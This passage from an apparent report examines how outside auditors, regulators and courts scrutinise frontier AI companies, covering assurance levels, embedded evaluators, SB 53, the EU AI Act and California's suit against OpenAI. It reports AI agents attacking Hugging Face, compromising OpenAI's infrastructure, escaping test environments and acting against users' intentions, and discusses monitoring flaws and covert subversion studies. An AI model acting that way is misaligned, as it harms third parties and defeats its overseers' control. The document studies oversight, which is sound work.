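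Suppose a company claims that its chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to flatter users' politics. With black-box access, an assessor can look for flattering answers, but finding none would be weak evidence for the claim. With white-box access, the assessor could check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between users who say they are liberal and those who say they are conservative. If it didn't, the model would have nothing to base the flattery on. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading this activity are still imperfect.

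| Access | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The product refuses a set of dangerous requests | Whether the model or a separate filter refused them |
| Black-box, with filters switched off | The model fails at a dangerous task even without its filters | Whether it has abilities the tests didn't bring out |
| White-box | A little retraining does not bring out a hidden ability | What the developers knew, and why they made their choices |
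| Training data and records | The company removed abuse images before training | Whether staff followed the written procedure elsewhere |
| Decision records and staff interviews | Reviewers saw the test results before they approved the release | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for an informative audit, because they show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Black-box access may be enough to assess a hiring tool's selection rates, but it can't settle a claim about how a company trained a model or decided to release it. An assessment report should therefore state the level of access next to the result, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

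### Four levels of assurance

Access is only one part of an audit's depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
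| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews, all safeguards removable | Carelessness; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
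| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that existing assessments had reached AAL-1 at best and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

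The levels are meant partly to prevent "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company is mistaken for a finding about the whole. Auditors might correctly conclude that a public chatbot is well protected while the company's engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. A company might also guard its product carefully but store the model's weights insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

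Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. The levels are still just as useful for reading a report, but this interest is a reason to want evidence from pilots that an AAL-2 audit finds enough extra problems to justify its cost.

### Government institutes and hired firms

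Government institutes have had unusually deep access to some safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). From May 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. It received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It could also have particular protections switched off to test the others separately.

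The two teams met about once a week, and the UK institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its product or retrained its filters in response to some of the reports. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two security flaws in the released version. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

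These are good results for a voluntary arrangement, though OpenAI wrote the account. The institutes had advantages that real attackers lack, so their successes don't show that an ordinary criminal could have done the same. They also tested particular safeguards and products, but not whether OpenAI's leaders follow the company's rules when deciding on a release.

Outside testing can cause harm. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by third parties, including the UK institute, and had gone beyond the intended limits of the tests. The models were running with reduced safeguards at the time. An access agreement therefore has to specify who is responsible for containing the model, as well as who may examine it.

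The outside firms that Google and Microsoft hire bring skills the companies lack, but the client normally decides what the firm examines and what happens to its report. Neither company appears to publish these contracts, so readers can't tell whether a firm was free to publish a bad result.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different arrangement, assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report in May. METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could deliberately cause harm there, including what harm they could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

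The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The problem therefore wasn't confined to one experiment, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how thoroughly each company looked for incidents.

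According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, which gave them considerable control over it. METR also stated publicly that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they have METR's assessment of whether it mattered.

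The four companies, which did not include Microsoft, all took part on similar terms, so none could be singled out merely for giving outside assessors access.

### What certificates cover

Companies often cite certificates as proof of outside scrutiny, and buyers commonly see two of them, ISO 42001 and SOC 2. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To get a certificate, an organisation must show an outside certification body that it has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. The certificate covers the organisation's management system within a stated scope and doesn't certify that any particular model is safe.

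SOC 2 is strictly a report, not a certificate. An independent accounting firm examines a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A hospital that wants to know whether a supplier controls access to patient data should ask for a Type 2 report, but that report doesn't cover whether the supplier's chatbot gives dangerous advice.

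OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach is "informed by" standards including ISO 42001. That wording doesn't mean anyone has certified the company, so a buyer should ask for the certificate, its date and the products it covers.

| Arrangement | Who sets the question | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The institute and the company, by agreement | The tested safeguards held up against skilled attackers |
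| Firm hired by the developer | Usually the developer | The firm found no serious fault within its instructions |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, with the companies' participation | A finding about internal agents at four companies over one month |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The standard; the company proposes the scope | The organisation has a working system for managing AI |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Accounting criteria; the company chooses the optional subjects | The stated controls worked during the stated period |

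### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in outside investigators, and the terms it set show how access affects a report.

According to METR (2026), the team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July.

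OpenAI first invited the team for two days from 29 July and then asked them back twice, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. The investigators could read the agents' logs only in the building, where they stayed until ten at night. OpenAI eventually gave them more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Even if all of these had been available from the start, each of the three investigators would have had to read more than 50 a day. They used AI models to help, but Wijk found the models "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. Another day might well have changed the report again. Cotra said the team's view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, and that they understood some central points, such as how the agents organised themselves, only on the last day.

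The agreement also left out important events. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation or its repair plans. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thought the infrastructure compromise was probably more important than the part they studied. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the full two months of the incident, but in less depth than the investigators' 91 pages on their part of it. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

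The Decoder reported that METR had wanted investigators in a full investigation to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected this to take weeks or months. A six-day investigation that excluded earlier training incidents could produce a good account of what the agents did, but much less evidence of why they did it or whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

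OpenAI called the collaboration "an important precedent". Its strengths were that OpenAI admitted the investigators without any apparent obligation to do so, and that they could disclose what they had left out and state that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions important to their conclusions. These disclosures also let readers see how narrow the investigation was.

A separate pilot that summer gave assessors deeper access but weaker publication rights. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its devices on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received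 a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company for a time, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give these evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for the first phase. It would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

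The table draws on the terms quoted by thezvi. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

| Organisation | Question | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of monitoring still to be agreed | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
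| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Lessons and findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim requires different evidence. Apollo has to see what the training rewarded to assess the first, and records of what models did during internal use to assess the third.

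OpenAI limits the evidence Apollo sees to agreed models and periods. It can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A finding that models "have not attempted" subversion would therefore apply only to the models and periods Apollo examined. If Apollo's report gives those dates, anyone quoting the finding should include them.

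OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the summer pilot's, but outsiders may still be unable to check Apollo's reasoning if the crucial evidence is confidential.

The rule on staff statements is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes by employees who know only part of a story. But it also gives the company a say over testimony about its own conduct, so readers of Apollo's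 reports should check how often OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They must also send any follow-up on confidential information through the company, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports. An employee with an awkward fact to share would have to let OpenAI know about the contact, and after the October dismissals, some would probably keep quiet.

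This falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Most employees can ask a colleague a question without prior approval. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

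OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. A gradual start is reasonable for work this sensitive, but OpenAI could have said in November that the pilots fell short of employee-like access and given a date for providing it.

thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The follow-up planned with Transluce comes closest, because it would cover how test results influence decisions to release models. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the first phase of its project concentrates on one training run.

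Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. That sounds closer to the September promises. An outsider should still ask Anthropic the same questions about messages, staff and redactions, since OpenAI also used the phrase "employee-like access" before it settled its terms.

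### What Google and Microsoft offer

Google has opened its models to several kinds of outside test. It signed the White House accord but does not appear to have announced embedded evaluators like OpenAI's. Its most original offer is double-blind testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes tests in which the developer can't see the questions and the assessor can't see the model's weights.

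The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the parties first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and the model's weights then entered a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can prove which code it is running. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model on unused safety prompts, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with private questions about content harmful in Singapore.

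A double-blind test keeps Google from training its next model on the questions, but AVERI could still examine only the model's answers. It can't show why Google released a model or whether its reviewers saw the results. For assessors to check either, Google would have to open its records and let them interview staff.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release, a step that could later become mandatory, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Thirty days would be enough for some AAL-1 tests but is much less than an AAL-2 audit needs. The review may also start after the developer has begun using the model internally.

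Microsoft seems to give outsiders the least to inspect. It hires red-teamers and works with CAISI, but it appears to have no public agreement setting out what assessors may see, whom they may interview or what they may publish. A customer with enough buying power could ask for those terms before signing a contract.

### Confidentiality, payment and commercial ties

AI companies want to protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and they also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA. This worry is plausible because METR and Apollo each work with several competing developers.

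Other industries have found ways to manage similar risks. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points to inspections of nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also want to protect their intellectual property. Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors run tests remotely while the model's weights stay on the company's servers, or giving them full access in a secure room on site. They add that employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

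These measures protect a model's weights better than they protect ideas. A researcher who works on a laptop that never leaves the building can still remember a training method. Non-disclosure agreements help, as would the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people who move between auditing and industry. Secrecy is a much stronger reason for these restrictions than for forbidding an assessor to say that something was redacted.

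Payment creates a different conflict, because an assessor who depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to publish a finding that could end the contract. METR avoids this by refusing payment for such work, but then somebody else has to cover the cost. At $1 million or more each, ten AAL-2 audits a year would cost at least $10 million. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

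Assessors who refuse a fee still depend on developers for access. METR and Redwood acknowledge in a footnote to their Hugging Face report that their work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite its writers back. An agreement covering several assessments in advance would reduce that pressure, as would a common fund that pays assessors chosen by someone other than the developer.

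An assessor's other business with a laboratory can matter more than the fee. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they examine. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it pays Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture has staff and experience that small non-profits lack, but by publishing a damaging report it would risk its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

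OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question about independence. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like technical help than an outside check, and OpenAI shouldn't count it as both.

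### A checklist for an access agreement

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to raise urgent problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo also warns that the work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

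Assessors also need to be free to withhold a verdict. Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. If an agreement requires an assessor to reach a conclusion, the system card may include a reassuring statement based on weak evidence.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it. For that to work, the agreement must allow auditors to report the refusal. Both sides can use the list below before they sign, and readers can use it afterwards to judge the published report.

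| Subject | What the agreement should settle |
|---|---|
| Claims | The exact claims under test, and whether the assessor can add one when new evidence appears |
| Systems and dates | Every model version and period covered, including internal use, and how the assessor can confirm that the tested version is the one in use |
| Evidence | The logs, training records, decision records and computing power available, with a written reason for anything withheld |
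| Staff | Whom the assessor can interview without a company representative, and how other employees can make contact without fear of punishment |
| Time | Days on site, the date by which records must arrive, and a right to more time if they arrive late |
| Containment | Who keeps the model inside the test environment, who can shut it down and who must report an escape |
| Confidentiality | Rules on devices, secure rooms and later jobs with competitors |
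| Money | Who pays, whether payment depends on the result, and all other business, shares or job offers between the parties |
| Publication | A deadline, the permitted grounds for redaction, and the right to say what kind of material is missing and whether it matters |
| Staff statements | A deadline for the company to confirm or refuse a statement, and the right to publish the number of refusals |
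| No verdict | The right to stop, or to report that the evidence was too weak for a conclusion |
| Urgent findings | A named board committee that must receive them, a deadline for its answer, and whether a release has to wait |
| Repairs | The right to test each fix and publish whether it worked |

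## Using the law to hold a company to its framework

Outside assessors can report that a company broke a promise, but they can't fine it or order it to change. Governments and courts can do both if the law gives the promise some effect. A legislature can require a company to publish a framework and follow it. A regulator can treat a broken promise as deception, because customers may have relied on the promise. In a lawsuit over an injury, the framework can be evidence that the company knew about a danger and had decided what to do about it.

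Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital could show that the developer skipped a test that its own framework called for and that would probably have exposed the danger. The court wouldn't have to accept the framework as the legal standard of care, and the hospital would still have to prove that skipping the test contributed to the harm.

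### California's SB 53

California has gone furthest towards making a company's own framework binding. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and affiliates' revenue towards its threshold of $500 million a year. Microsoft exceeds the revenue threshold, but selling access to OpenAI's models would not by itself make it a frontier developer.

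The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how much outside assessment is enough. A July 2025 version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final Act does not. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

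| Duty under SB 53 | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | No later than deployment |
| Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | No later than deployment |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
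| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Report a critical safety incident to the same office | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours |

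A system card can serve as the transparency report. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. If it did the same today with a model above the computing threshold, it would probably break the law. But the law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, and a company might try to claim that exception for a preview.

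An event generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so California's reporting deadline would have applied only if the agents had deceived their developer in this way.

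SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

An assessor still has to read the framework, because the Act enforces whatever the company wrote. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under its clause on rivals and met the clause's conditions, it could argue that it had complied. Promises in a blog post may not be part of the framework, although the ban on false statements could still apply to them. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. Investigators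 should therefore know what to ask for.

### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53, as MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, noted before the bill was signed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Under the terms announced then, large developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet provide a remedy for anything that happened in 2026.

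Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on frontier AI, but it could still override state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A successful lawsuit could block a state law, although the order itself can't repeal one.

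SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. This could matter for Google's and OpenAI's classified military work, about which outsiders already have the least evidence.

### The European Union's code and powers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models regardless of what they have promised. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the whole code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign at all.

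Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission said in its invitation to sign that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhered to the code. The safety and security chapter commits makers of the most advanced models to adopting and carrying out a risk framework. All three companies' frameworks for such models are therefore also part of their evidence that they comply with EU law.

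The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models and demand corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

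The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources say the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January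 (Newsit, *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the companies' argument succeeds, the Commission could still punish a provider for skipping a required evaluation of a released model, but it would have much less power over dangerous experiments on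 unreleased ones.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. His office had served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The complaint's caption cites two older laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither requires the state to show a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, which may be why Bonta chose them.

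The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If the state proves both allegations, it will have used OpenAI's promises against it without needing a law that made them binding.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests the public list was far from complete. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were losses of control the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

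The state wants court orders, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The total would be $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

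OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those steps could persuade a court to order fewer changes. But other laboratories' failures are a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own controls. No court has ruled on the allegations.

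### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also treat a broken promise as deception. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said the FTC plans to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from executives, and that the first steps came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

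The day before the FTC's confirmation, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft did not sign. The one-page accord commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures problems get fixed.

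Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't say who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. OpenAI could presumably count its embedded evaluators towards the promise, even if they get little access.

The accord could still have some legal effect. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, in which the companies write that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could treat that statement as deceptive.

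### What happens if a company skips a test

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for cyberattack capabilities before every major release. It skips the test to meet a launch date, then writes in the system card that it completed every assessment the framework requires, but nobody is hurt.

| Legal basis | Who could find out | Who could act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A reader who notices the missing result; safety staff; state investigators | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million for skipping the test and $1 million for the false statement |
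| EU AI Act | The AI Office, by requesting records; staff or business customers | European Commission | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and possibly restricted access to the market |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | State investigators, by subpoena | California's attorney general, among others | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | The FTC, through formal demands | The FTC | Usually an order at first, with fines if the company breaks it |
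| White House accord | The outside auditor or the board committee | The board committee | None |
| Private lawsuit | An injured person's lawyers, through court disclosure | The injured person | None here, because nobody was hurt |

California would have the simplest case on paper, because skipping the test violates the framework, which in turn violates SB 53. The company might defend the system card by showing that its writers honestly and reasonably believed the test had taken place, but that wouldn't excuse the missing test. If the framework promised the test only "where appropriate", however, the state would first have to prove that the test was appropriate.

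Detecting a violation is the harder problem. The transparency report must summarise the company's assessments and their results, so readers might notice a missing cyber result, but a vague summary could hide the omission. California law protects safety staff who report the violation. The European Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The EU's AI Office can request test records without waiting for a tip, whereas SB 53 doesn't give California a routine right to inspect them.

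Even if California had a 10% chance of catching the company, the expected penalty under SB 53 would be at most $200,000. A week's delay to a flagship model could easily cost more. The EU's maximum fine is a much stronger deterrent, provided the company believes the Commission will impose it. A letter from researchers and civil-society groups, quoted by Soares, argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances".

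### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Enforceable frameworks give companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, while one that promised only three and ran them all has complied, even if the first company's model is much safer. Lawyers can also protect a company by replacing "will" with "may" or adding "as appropriate". A framework written mainly to avoid liability would be less useful to the engineers who have to follow it.

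Companies also weaken promises that nobody can enforce. Google deleted its exclusions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and OpenAI published its clause on rivals that April. Both changes came before California passed SB 53, so liability under that Act can't explain them. When Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, it could deny that it had broken its commitments because no authority was responsible for deciding whether it had.

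OpenAI's pause over Astra shows that a voluntary promise can affect a company's conduct even when keeping it requires considerable sacrifice. But customers and the public can't safely rely on a promise that the company can abandon when it becomes too burdensome, so the case for enforcement is stronger. The risk that enforcement will lead companies to make weaker promises is a reason for the law to set a minimum as well. The EU does this to some extent, since a company can't escape the AI Act's duties by writing a shorter framework. California requires frameworks to cover certain subjects but leaves most of the substance to the company.

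California's rule on revisions helps a little because a company that weakens its framework must publish the new text and a justification. An assessor can compare versions from before and after January 2026 and list every duty that became optional. The penalty is also small for a company of this size, so fear of it would be a weak excuse for cutting an important safeguard.

### How little of this law covers fairness

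SB 53 would not help a woman whom a hiring tool rejected because of her sex. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised models, and models that evade control. One person missing out on a job is far below its threshold for harm. Help Net Security reports that the EU's duties for the most advanced models do include threats to fundamental rights. But the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will cover hiring and credit tools, don't apply until 2 December 2027.

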